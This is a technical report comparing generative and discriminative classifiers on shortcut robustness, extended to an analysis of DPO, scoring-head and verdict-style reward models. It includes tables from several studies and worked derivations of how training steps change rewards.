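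The table gives accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. Shifted data means the new hospital for Camelyon and the worst group for every other dataset. The "best alternative" is the highest result among standard training and three discriminative methods designed to counter shortcuts or imbalance.

| Dataset | Familiar data, standard | Familiar data, generative | Shifted data, standard | Shifted data, best alternative | Shifted data, generative |
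|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on shifted data in all five cases, although it led by only half a point on CelebA. It was trained without information about which features were spurious, and Li and colleagues chose settings without using worst-group accuracy.

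The image classifiers differed in size and pretraining as well as in type. The generative classifiers were diffusion models with 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did not close the gap in accuracy, so size is an unlikely explanation. The diffusion models also used a pretrained image encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple encoder fitted only to the training images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above a discriminative network's 32.2%, and accuracy at Camelyon's new hospital rose to 93.8%.

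On CivilComments, the text dataset, the generative classifier had 42 million parameters and the classifier it was compared with had 67 million. Both started from random weights. The generative classifier scored 8.1 points higher than standard training in the worst group but 10.8 points lower on familiar data. This tradeoff needs closer examination because CivilComments is the only one of the five datasets that involves language.

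### What the worst group measures on CivilComments

*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of CivilComments, defines 16 groups of comments. Each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, has one group of toxic comments that mention it and one group of non-toxic comments that mention it. A classifier does badly in one group if it flags harmless comments about Black people, and in another if it misses toxic comments about Christians.

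Toxic comments are scarce, so an ordinary classifier misses many of them. In *WILDS*, a pretrained discriminative model scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst group. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training, without using any information about identities, raised the worst group to 69.2% and lowered the average only to 89.8%. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, likewise attribute most of the imbalance among the 16 groups to the scarcity of toxic comments. In the training data, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones for every identity. For example, 25,373 comments that mention men are non-toxic and 4,437 are toxic.

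A real identity shortcut remains after the classes are balanced. *WILDS* uses a related balancing method and reports 92.6% accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Christians and 72.2% on those that mention Black people. Some of this difference may come from noisier labels, since annotators may disagree more about some groups than about others.

The generative text classifier in effect balances the classes. Li and colleagues leave the class frequencies out of Bayes' rule, which treats toxic and non-toxic comments as equally common. If 11% of comments are toxic, the missing term is $\ln(0.89/0.11) \approx 2.1$ in favour of "non-toxic". Without it, the classifier flags any comment whose text is even slightly more likely under the toxic class. It should therefore catch more toxic comments but raise more false alarms, which would explain the observed improvement in worst-group performance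 and decline in average performance.

The fairer comparison is thus with the discriminative classifier with balanced classes, which reached 58.1% accuracy in the worst group and 90.1% on familiar data. Against it, the generative classifier's worst-group lead shrinks to 3.3 points, and its accuracy on familiar data is 10.3 points lower. However, Li and colleagues show that, across many training runs, generative classifiers have higher worst-group accuracy than discriminative ones with the same accuracy on familiar data. A sharper test would lower the discriminative classifier's threshold for "toxic" until its accuracy on familiar data also fell to 79.8%, and then compare worst-group accuracy.

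### Moving the label from the end to the beginning

Li and colleagues tested whether predicting text helps simply because it teaches a network better features, as pretraining does. They trained one autoregressive architecture on CivilComments with three objectives. A model that learned only to predict the label, $p(y \mid x)$, reached 35.7% accuracy in the worst group. A second model, with the class token at the end, learned to predict the text, $p(x)$, and then the label, and reached 35.4%. A third, with the class token at the beginning, learned $p(x \mid y)$ and reached 61.4%.

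The order matters because it determines whether the model can use the label to predict each word. If the label comes last, the model predicts the words without knowing the class, and its separate prediction of the label can still rest on a shortcut. Putting the label first means the difference between the two classes has to show up in the probabilities of the words themselves. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar conclusion about images in *Chroma-VAE*, finding that also training the model to reconstruct its input did not prevent shortcuts. They instead confined the classifier to one part of the network's internal representation, where the shortcut collected, and trained a second classifier on the rest.

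In a newer study, *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with the label in either position and found the opposite effect of label order on the same dataset.

| Model | Label first, average | Label first, worst group | Label last, average | Label last, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.8% | 61.4% | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 30 million parameters | 89.7% | 27.1% | 91.6% | 52.9% |
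| Kasa and colleagues, 120 million parameters | 90.0% | 36.7% | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Kasa and colleagues, pretrained | 88.3% | 32.8% | 92.5% | 40.6% |

BERT, a discriminative encoder, scored between 38.1% and 44.8% in the worst group, so the label-first models of Kasa and colleagues also performed worse than a model with ordinary discriminative training.

Differences in how the two studies treat class frequency may explain much of the conflict. Kasa and colleagues describe their rule as assuming equally common classes, but their formula sums over the whole sequence, including the label token, and the probability of that token would reflect how common the class is. The results of their smallest label-first model also suggest that class frequency matters. It had an average accuracy of 88.6%, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of zero, exactly the scores of a classifier that calls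 every comment non-toxic. It had failed to learn the rare class, which is a different fault from relying on a demographic shortcut. Kasa and colleagues also chose their models by weighted F1, which gives the common class more influence, whereas Li and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy averaged equally over the classes. Until someone repeats both experiments with the same treatment of class frequency, the CivilComments results are weak evidence for either side.

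### A Gaussian model of core and spurious features

Li and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which they could control how reliable each feature was. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- The spurious feature equals $yB$ in 90% of examples and $-yB$ in the other 10%, so $B$ sets its size.
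- The 1,024 noise features follow a normal distribution with mean zero, whatever the label.

The generative method is linear discriminant analysis and the discriminative one is logistic regression. Discriminant analysis uses the weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1})$, where $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within a class. The features here are independent within each class, so with unlimited data each weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance:

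$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2} \approx \frac{4.4}{B}$$

A generative classifier gives a large weight to a core feature that varies little within a class. At $\sigma = 0.15$, a typical core value of 1 adds 89 to the score and the spurious feature can subtract only 4.4, so the classifier effectively ignores the shortcut. At $\sigma = 0.6$, the same core value adds only 5.6, so the shortcut can nearly cancel it.

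Logistic regression would also ignore the shortcut at $\sigma = 0.15$ if it had unlimited data. It has trouble with small training sets, where it can memorise examples through the noise. When some linear rule fits every training example, gradient descent leads logistic regression towards the smallest weights that classify them all correctly by a fixed margin. In the main experiment, each noise feature has variance 0.36, so the noise in one example has a squared length of about $1{,}024 \times 0.36 \approx 369$. Fitting 32 examples through noise alone needs weights with a squared length of only about $32/369 \approx 0.09$, whereas fitting them through the core feature alone needs more than 1. Using the core feature therefore barely reduces the size of the weights needed, and the spurious feature is nearly as useful.

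In the experiments, the two methods had similar accuracy on familiar data, but logistic regression did much worse on the minority groups. It gave the spurious feature substantial weight until it had thousands of examples, while discriminant analysis gave the feature almost none after 16. The estimated covariance matrix has no inverse with so few examples, so the 16-example result also depends on what the software uses in place of the inverse.

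### When the core feature becomes unreliable

The result reversed when Li and colleagues raised $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 0.6, and discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. They explain that a generative classifier favours the features that predict the label most consistently, and at $\sigma = 0.6$ the core feature no longer stands out for its consistency.

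Misspecification makes this worse, because discriminant analysis treats the spurious feature as normally distributed although it takes only two values. The feature should contribute $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ to the log odds, but discriminant analysis gives it 4.4, twice as much. Logistic regression can learn the correct weight. The error rates below come from the formulas for unlimited data.

| Core feature | Minority error, discriminant analysis | Minority error, logistic regression |
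|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.15$ | about 0% | about 0% |
| $\sigma = 0.6$ | 37% | 16% |

Li and colleagues drew phase diagrams showing whether a generative classifier or logistic regression does better with 32 training examples, as the size of the spurious feature and the variance of the noise change. With strong noise, the generative classifier does better on both familiar and shifted data, because logistic regression overfits. With weak noise, logistic regression does better on both. With moderate noise and a large spurious feature, logistic regression does better on familiar data and the generative classifier does better on shifted data. The reverse almost never occurs. In diagrams with a larger $\sigma$, the generative classifier relies more on the spurious and noise features.

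They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the strong-noise region, CelebA and CivilComments in the middle region, and Camelyon on the border between the two. They inferred these positions from the classifiers' results, without measuring noise or shortcut strength in the datasets, so the maps can't yet be used to predict which method will perform better on new data.

Kasa and colleagues object that discriminant analysis has an exact formula for its weights, while logistic regression weights are found by iterative search. They ran a similar experiment with two small neural networks of about 17,000 and 18,000 parameters, both trained by gradient descent. The generative network, which predicted each feature from the class and the earlier features, did worse than the other network in the minority groups. Its performance fell to near chance as they added noise features, and more data did not close the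 gap. The ranking was the same for a pair of small transformers.

These generative networks also model each feature with a single normal distribution, but the spurious feature clusters around two values within each class. They probably exaggerate that feature's importance for the same reason discriminant analysis does. A language model can assign any probabilities to the next token, so it does not have this particular defect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about wrong assumptions than about generative text classifiers.

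### Shortcuts in writing style and image backgrounds

Kasa and colleagues also tested a shortcut based only on wording. They had a language model rewrite film reviews in youth slang or Shakespearean English without changing the opinion. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. They assigned the styles at random in the test set. The worst-group accuracy of the label-first GPT-2 fell to nearly zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, and the gap grew steadily as the correlation strengthened.

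This experiment comes closest to the surface features that cause problems for preference judges. Its weaknesses are that the two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as fitting criterion, and that Kasa and colleagues trained them with a single random seed. The style also affects nearly every word, so a score that adds up word probabilities may overcount it, as naive Bayes overcounts repeated words.

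*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel from images. It compared a pretrained diffusion model, which picks the caption that best helps it reconstruct an image, with OpenCLIP, which matches images and captions directly. Changing the colour or texture of the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points and OpenCLIP's by 6 to 7. The diffusion score adds up errors over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object. However, the diffusion classifier was less likely than OpenCLIP to give one object the colour or shape of its neighbour. Neither model had learned from labels for the test tasks, so the study is better evidence of how a summed score behaves than of how generative training affects reliance on shortcuts.

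### How consistent is quality in preference data?

None of these papers applies the Gaussian model to preference data, so this is an extrapolation. The core feature would be the difference in quality between two answers, and the spurious features would be differences in length or format. Low core variance would mean the better answer wins by a similar, clear margin in almost every pair. Mathematics problems with checkable results come close to this if annotators reliably choose the correct solution, and so does code that either passes or fails its tests.

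Open-ended chat is probably far from the low-noise conditions that favor generative classifiers. Annotators disagree about which answer is better, and a judge has to infer quality from the text, but it can measure length and count headings almost exactly. In the Gaussian model, the core feature alone still identifies the correct label 95% of the time at $\sigma = 0.6$. If quality alone identified the preferred answer in only 75% of pairs, $\sigma$ would be about 1.5, well past the point where the generative advantage disappeared in Li and colleagues' experiment.

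The shortcuts may be weaker too. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, discriminant analysis would give length a contribution of 0.42, close to the correct 0.41, while a typical difference in quality would contribute 0.9. Length alone would not decide most pairs, but length, headings and a confident tone together could, particularly if the judge treated them as independent evidence when they usually occur together. A generative judge should therefore be most likely to avoid shortcuts on tasks with checkable answers, and should have little or no advantage in chat.

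In Razin and colleagues' agreement task, the core feature is perfectly consistent, yet the likelihood-ratio judge handled rewording worse than the scoring head. The protection Li and colleagues describe may therefore not extend to a judge trained with DPO.

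## Where the DPO reward fits among generative and discriminative classifiers

DPO computes its score from text probabilities but trains on preference labels, which makes it a discriminative method by Ng and Jordan's definition. "Generative" can describe the form of a judge's score, when the score comes from the probability of the answer's text, or the fitting criterion, when training maximises the likelihood of the text along with the labels. Ng and Jordan, and later Liang and Jordan, compared criteria by keeping the family of models fixed and changing what training maximised. These classical results do not compare a DPO judge with a scoring head, because the two share a criterion and differ in form.

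In preference data, the input is a prompt with two answers and the label records which answer won, so the Bradley-Terry loss measures the likelihood of labels given inputs. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, accordingly describes reward model training as training a classifier. DPO's version of the loss does not favour a model that assigns the answers high probability. If training halved the probability of both answers, the two changes would cancel and the loss would stay the same. If the model were trained on the likelihood of the text instead, the same halving would raise the loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for each answer.

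This classification does not depend on the reference model. *L3Ms* (2024) describes a judge whose reward is the length-normalised log probability of the answer, with no reference model. Like the DPO reward, it is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so it combines a generative form with a discriminative criterion.

### One model, two sets of parameters

Manning's lecture slides, *Maxent Models and Discriminative Estimation*, use a small example to show how the criterion changes what a model's probabilities mean. A naive Bayes classifier predicts whether the two traffic lights at a crossing are working from their colors. The lights work six times in seven, with one red and the other green, and are broken the rest of the time, with both red.

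Naive Bayes, fitted by counting, gives "broken" a probability of 1/7 and each working light an even chance of being red. When both lights are red, the score is $\frac{1}{7} \times 1 \times 1 = \frac{4}{28}$ for "broken" and $\frac{6}{7} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{6}{28}$ for "working". The model therefore gives a 60% probability that the lights work, although working lights are never both red.

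Raising the probability of "broken" from 1/7 to 1/2 changes the comparison to 1/2 against 1/8, so the classifier correctly labels the lights "broken", with a probability of 80%. The other cases don't change, because a green light already rules out "broken". The new parameter overstates how often the lights break, but it gives better labels. Training only to predict the labels would push it further, towards one.

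The same applies to DPO. The trained model's probabilities only have to produce the right differences between log ratios, so they need not match how often people write a given answer.

Klein and Manning, in *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models*, made the same change on real language data in 2002. One of their tasks was to decide which meaning a word has in its context, such as whether "bank" refers to money or a river. They kept the features and the smoothing and changed only the fitting criterion. Manning's slides give the results:

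| Fitting criterion | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of words and labels | 86.8% | 73.6% |
| Likelihood of labels given words | 98.5% | 76.1% |

Fitting the labels raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the training data but by only 2.5 on new data, so much of the improvement was overfitting. Klein and Manning also varied the structure of their models, and found that discriminative fitting consistently raised test accuracy, while structures that model only the labels given the words tended to lower it. A model's structure and its fitting criterion can therefore have opposite effects, so it is risky to predict the effect of one from results about the other.

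Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, objects to the usual vocabulary but draws the line in the same place. He argues that a probabilistic model has only one correct likelihood, so discriminative training must really be ordinary training of a different model. Suppose the original model of inputs $x$ and classes $c$ has parameters $\theta$. The different model has a second, independent set $\theta'$:

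$$q(x, c \mid \theta, \theta') = p(c \mid x, \theta)\; p(x \mid \theta')$$

In the traffic example, $\theta'$ can include the one-in-seven rate at which the lights break, while $\theta$ takes whatever value gives the best labels. The two parameter sets do not affect each other, so maximising the joint likelihood of $q$ selects the same $\theta$ as discriminative training. The ordinary generative classifier is the special case $\theta = \theta'$. Dropping that constraint makes the model more flexible and its parameters less certain, which is consistent with the training and test results on word meanings. Minka adds that a prior can tie the two sets together loosely. This idea is related to objectives that mix text likelihood with preference labels.

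Like a scoring head, DPO can be seen as fitting a model of preferences without a separate model of where the answers come from.

### Form and criterion in one table

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of judge.

| | Trained on the likelihood of the answers | Trained on the preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Score from text probabilities** | Two language models, one fitted to chosen answers and one to rejected answers | DPO |
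| **Score from a hidden representation** | Gaussian classifier on frozen representations | Scoring head |

The Gaussian classifier uses a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Both representations in a pair also encode the prompt, so it makes sense to model the difference between them, $h_1 - h_2$. The classifier assumes that this difference follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ when the first answer is the chosen one and $-\mu$ when the second is, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both cases. The log odds that the first answer is the chosen one are then

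$$\langle 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu,\; h_1 - h_2 \rangle$$

Each answer's score is therefore an inner product with its representation, as it is for the scoring-head reward. When the network is frozen, the two judges in the bottom row form a generative-discriminative pair in Ng and Jordan's sense. They differ in the same way as discriminant analysis and logistic regression, which Xue and Titterington compared.

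The top row is nearly such a pair. A strict discriminative counterpart of the two separately fitted models would train both on the labels through their ratio. DPO trains only the numerator, and its denominator models ordinary answers rather than rejected ones.

Classical theory compares the two judges in the same row. But DPO and the scoring head are in the same column, so they share a criterion and differ only in form.

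Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret preference training as fitting a probability distribution, which makes it sound generative. They assume that an annotator has an implicit distribution $p^*$ over answers and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p^*(y_1)/(p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2))$. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum when $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to $p^*(y)$. This holds for any flexible enough reward function, including one with a scoring head, and for any sampling method that can produce every pair.

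In one simulation, 32,768 pairs of numbers were drawn uniformly between $-10$ and $10$ and labelled according to a distribution $p^*$ with two peaks. A small neural network trained on the labels recovered both peaks, although the numbers themselves had none. The network had learned the distribution of the annotator's preferences, which differs from the distribution of the inputs. Ng and Jordan's definition of a generative classifier concerns the inputs, so preference training remains discriminative.

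### What two separately fitted models would learn

Fitting one language model to the chosen answers and another to the rejected ones would give a preference judge that is generative in both senses. The following derivation of what it would learn is original to this report.

Take a single prompt, and suppose that both answers in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution $\pi(y)$. Let $w(y)$ be the average probability that $y$ beats another draw:

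$$w(y) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\, P(y \succ y')$$

An answer $y$ can become the chosen one in two ways. It can come first and beat the second draw, or come second and beat the first. Each has probability $\pi(y)\,w(y)$. The same reasoning applies to losing, so the two distributions are

$$p_{\text{chosen}}(y) = 2\,\pi(y)\,w(y), \qquad p_{\text{rejected}}(y) = 2\,\pi(y)\,\big(1 - w(y)\big)$$

With unlimited data and enough capacity, the two language models would learn these distributions exactly. The judge's score would be

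$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y)} = \ln\frac{w(y)}{1 - w(y)}$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ has cancelled, so an answer does not score higher just because its wording is common. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, $w(y)$ is an average of $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$ over other answers $y'$. Every term rises with $r(y)$, so the score ranks answers in the same order as the true reward.

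The gaps between the judge's scores are slightly wrong. Suppose three answers are equally common and have true rewards of 1, 0 and $-1$. Their win rates are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, so the judge scores them 0.87, 0 and $-0.87$. These scores give the best answer a 0.85 probability of beating the worst, but the true probability is 0.88. The error arises because the two models treat chosen and rejected answers as unrelated, although each chosen answer beat a particular rejected answer.

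Surface features can enter the score if the two answers come from different sources. Suppose every pair has one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, with typical rewards of $1$ and $-1$. Consider two unusual answers that both have a reward of 0, one in the strong model's recognisable style and one in the weak model's. The first is compared with weak answers and wins 73% of the time, while the second is compared with strong answers and wins 27% of the time. Their scores are $+1$ and $-1$, although they are equally good. A judge trained on the labels could avoid this mistake, because the gap of 2 between the typical rewards of the opposing answers explains the difference in win rates.

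Errors in the fitted models are probably a bigger problem. An answer that beats 70% of its rivals has a true score of only 0.85, and the judge computes this as the difference between two log probabilities that may each be in the hundreds. If one model overestimates the probability of every token by 1% and the other does not, the score of a 200-token answer changes by about 2, which is enough to reverse most comparisons. Longer answers accumulate more error. Errors that both models share would cancel, so starting both from the same pretrained model should help. But training on text likelihood improves each model's fit to its own answers and never directly corrects the difference between them.

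The shortcut protection found by Li and colleagues would also apply most naturally to this design, since each model has to predict every word of the texts in its class. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a method that comes close to this design, called Chain of Hindsight. It fine-tunes one language model on text in which a positive phrase introduces the preferred answer and a negative phrase introduces the other. Users then supply the positive phrase to get better answers. Comparing an answer's probability after each phrase would turn such a model into a judge.

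### A reward from two existing models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built a reward from the ratio of two existing models' probabilities. The DPO derivation permits this because, under mild conditions, any language model is the optimal result of training some other model on some reward, and the log ratio of the two gives that reward up to a constant for each prompt. They compared Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models by scoring every token in their shared vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

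The raw log ratio worked badly. Both models give most tokens a tiny probability, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be huge. A junk token with probabilities of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-11}$ has a log ratio of 6.9, ten times that of a word with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

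This lowers the junk token's score to about 0.00000003 and gives the ordinary word 0.26. To test the formula, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words connected with authority, then checked which scores could recover those words. The weighted ratio recovered them better than every alternative they tried.

With this score, the answer that Llama favoured most relative to Gemma was "Freedom", at 0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest score, $-0.39$, and scored below "Freedom" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. For this prompt, the largest difference in Gemma's favour was in formatting, with the lowest score, $-0.51$, going to the pair of asterisks that begins bold type in Markdown.

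The weighting is a problem for judging quality because it brings back the probability of the answer, which cancels in the ideal ratio. An excellent but unusual answer therefore gets a score near zero. Christian and colleagues wanted to compare the values that models express in single words, and ignoring improbable words makes sense for that purpose. Their results are still a reason to be cautious about ratios of separately trained models, because the raw ratio was least reliable where both probabilities were small.

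### Judges that answer "Yes" or write a verdict

"Generative reward model" now usually means a language model asked to judge answers, rather than DPO or a pair of fitted language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term for a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and writes which answer is better. An example prompt in the book includes an instruction not to let answer length influence the judgment, so users try to control at least one surface feature by instruction. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *IPO* (2025) uses a simpler version, which asks whether a single answer is suitable and ranks answers by the probability of "Yes".

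These judges generate text, but the text is a verdict on the answers. They do not model the answers themselves. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, train theirs with the loss

$$-\ln \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

where $I$ is a token that names the better answer. They describe this as using the language model as a classifier. When the judge also learns to write reasoning, the loss gains a term for the reasoning, which is again conditional on the two answers. By Ng and Jordan's definition, all of this is discriminative. These judges resemble the classifiers that read a text and then predict its label as the next token, which Kasa and colleagues called pseudo-generative.

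A "Yes" judge is even closer to a scoring head. If $U_{\text{Yes}}$ and $U_{\text{No}}$ are the rows for the two verdicts in the matrix that turns the hidden representation $h$ into next-token probabilities, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = \langle U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}},\; h \rangle$$

This is a scoring-head reward with $u = U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}$. The main difference from a randomly initialized head is that $u$ starts from the model's pretrained vectors for "Yes" and "No".

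Mahan and colleagues compared verdict judges with a scoring head, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without preference training, the model chose correctly in 52.3% of chat pairs when it answered at once and 67.8% when it reasoned first. After training on chat preferences, the scoring head, the verdict judge without reasoning and the best reasoning judge all reached about 73% to 74%. On unfamiliar kinds of task, they report that their verdict judges led scoring heads by 10% to 45%. Since both types train on labels, generative fitting cannot explain the lead. It could come from the pretrained model's skill at following judging instructions, from reading the two answers side by side, or from the extra computation of taking a majority vote over 32 samples for each verdict.

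Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, follow current usage in calling scoring heads "discriminative" and verdict judges "generative", although both losses they give maximise the likelihood of the preference label. They trained one judge of each type on the same data. The verdict judge ranked answers much better, but lost most of this advantage when they used its verdict probability as a reward in reinforcement learning. One reason they give is that the probabilities tend to collapse when the judge reasons first, so they carry little information about how much better an answer is. Using the number of other answers each answer beats as the reward worked better, and raised the trained model's result on a chat benchmark from 35.8% to 41.3%.

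Razin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with DPO. They trained a "Yes" judge, described in their appendices, to answer "Yes" after chosen answers and "No" after rejected ones, without writing out any reasoning. On the agreement task, it ranked the paraphrased answers perfectly, as the scoring head did. The table shows its ranking accuracy on real preference data, averaged over six language models and three random seeds.

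| Training data | Test data | "Yes" judge | Likelihood-ratio judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Token-level shift | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Domain shift | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Token-level shift | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Domain shift | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The "Yes" judge performed better than the likelihood-ratio judge on changed wording in both settings. After chat training it did worse on new domains, mainly because of one set of mathematics problems on which it scored 49.7% and the likelihood-ratio judge scored 73.7%. A scoring head trained on the same chat data scored within about half a point of the "Yes" judge on both changed wording and new domains.

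Reading a score from a language model's token probabilities is therefore not enough to cause DPO's weakness to rewording. The "Yes" judge also gets its score from token probabilities, but it uses the probability of a verdict that comes after the whole answer, whereas DPO uses the probabilities of the answer's own words. The comparison is imperfect because Razin and colleagues trained the "Yes" judge on each answer separately and not with the Bradley-Terry loss.

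### Which classical predictions carry over

Ng and Jordan's predictions about learning speed and final error concern what changes when a classifier is trained to model the inputs instead of predicting the labels. DPO and a scoring head are both trained to predict labels, so the analysis does not imply that DPO should learn faster from a few hundred pairs or end up with a higher error. If both judges are flexible enough to express the annotators' preferences, they should converge on the same ranking as the data grow.

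The theory also does not imply that DPO will double count words with similar meanings. Unlike naive Bayes, DPO adjusts the contributions of all the words together, so it can learn to divide the credit among "certainly", "clearly" and "definitely". Two separately fitted language models would be more prone to double counting.

The shortcut results give no reason to expect DPO to resist shortcuts better than a scoring head does. Li and colleagues attribute the robustness of generative classifiers to a lasting training signal, which both DPO and a scoring head lack. In the chat experiments of Razin and colleagues, the training loss of both judges ended below 0.04, so the average training signal from a pair had fallen below 4% of its maximum.

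Misspecification carries over, but it affects both judges, and the theory does not determine which network comes closer to the truth. Both judges also rely on the Bradley-Terry model of annotators. Dumoulin and colleagues show that wrong assumptions about how annotators choose can produce badly adapted models, and they warn that a population with diverse viewpoints may be hard to learn from. Changing the form of the score would not fix these problems.

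The remaining difference between the two judges is in their features. Razin and colleagues show that when the network is frozen and every answer is a single token, both judges are logistic regressions. The scoring head's features are the difference between the representations of the two answers. DPO's features combine the prompt's representation with the identities of the two tokens, so every token in the vocabulary has its own weights. With a representation of 2,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the scoring head learns 2,000 weights and DPO learns 200 million. Classical bounds for linear classifiers suggest that DPO could need far more examples in the worst case, but these bounds are a poor guide to what gradient descent does in practice. The effect on reworded answers depends on which weights a training pair changes.

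## How one training step changes each kind of reward

A training step on one preference pair also changes the rewards of answers outside the pair, and these changes determine how a judge treats wording it has never seen. For both judges, Razin and colleagues calculated how one small gradient step on a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ changes the reward of another answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They kept only terms proportional to the step size $\eta$, which is accurate when steps are small.

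They also freeze the network that produces the hidden representations. Training can then change only the scoring-head judge's weight vector $u$ and the likelihood-ratio judge's output matrix $U$, which has one row $U_v$ for each token $v$. Training usually changes the whole network, but developers have built competitive reward models on frozen networks, so the simplification has some basis in practice.

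### One step on "yes" over "no"

The scoring-head reward is $\langle u, h\rangle$, so its gradient with respect to $u$ is simply $h$. A step on the Bradley-Terry loss moves $u$ by $\eta g\,(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$, where $g = \sigma(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+))$ is the strength of the push and equals one half for a tie. The new answer's reward changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{head}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\rangle$$

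One training step raises the reward of an answer whose representation has a larger inner product with the chosen answer's representation than with the rejected answer's.

In an invented example, the judge trains on a preference for "yes" over "no". The representations of the prompt with each answer are $(1, 1)$ for "yes", $(1, -1)$ for "no", $(1, 0.8)$ for "sure" and $(1, -0.9)$ for "nope". Starting from $u = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, one training step gives $u = 0.1 \times 0.5 \times (0, 2) = (0, 0.1)$. The reward is now 0.08 for "sure" and $-0.09$ for "nope", a gap of 0.17, although neither word was in the training pair.

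For a one-word answer, the likelihood-ratio judge computes $\ln \pi(y \mid x)$ as $\langle U_y, h_x\rangle$ minus a normalising term that is the same for every word. That term cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, so the gap is

$$\beta\,\langle U_{y^+} - U_{y^-},\, h_x\rangle + \text{a constant from the reference model}$$

A training step on this gap adds $\eta g\beta\, h_x$ to the row for "yes", subtracts the same amount from the row for "no", and leaves every other row unchanged.

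For example, suppose the vocabulary has only these four words, their output rows equal the four vectors above, and the prompt's representation is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Setting $\beta = 1$ keeps the numbers readable. A smaller $\beta$ would shrink the values in the last column without changing their order.

| Answer | Starting probability | Scoring-head reward after one step | Likelihood-ratio reward after one step |
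|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.44 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| no | 0.09 | −0.100 | −0.068 |
| sure | 0.37 | 0.080 | −0.018 |
| nope | 0.10 | −0.090 | −0.018 |

"Sure" loses reward even though it means the same as "yes". The step raised the probability of "yes" by more than it lowered the probability of "no", and the four probabilities must add up to one, so the probabilities of "sure" and "nope" fell. "Nope" loses exactly as much reward as "sure", so the two are tied.

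### Why more training does not break the tie

Razin and colleagues prove that this tie lasts however long training runs. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The hidden representations stay fixed.
- Every training answer is a single token.
- Each judge is able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- The step size is below a fixed limit.

The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appear as answers in the training data. Both judges reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the likelihood-ratio judge's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 throughout training.

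The proof of the second claim is short. The training loss depends only on gaps like the one above, so it contains only the rows of tokens that occur as training answers. The gradient for any other row is zero, and that row keeps its initial value. The reference model is the model before training. For two unseen tokens $a$ and $b$, the difference in reward after $t$ steps is therefore

$$\beta\,\langle U_a(t) - U_b(t),\, h_x\rangle - \beta\,\langle U_a(0) - U_b(0),\, h_x\rangle = 0$$

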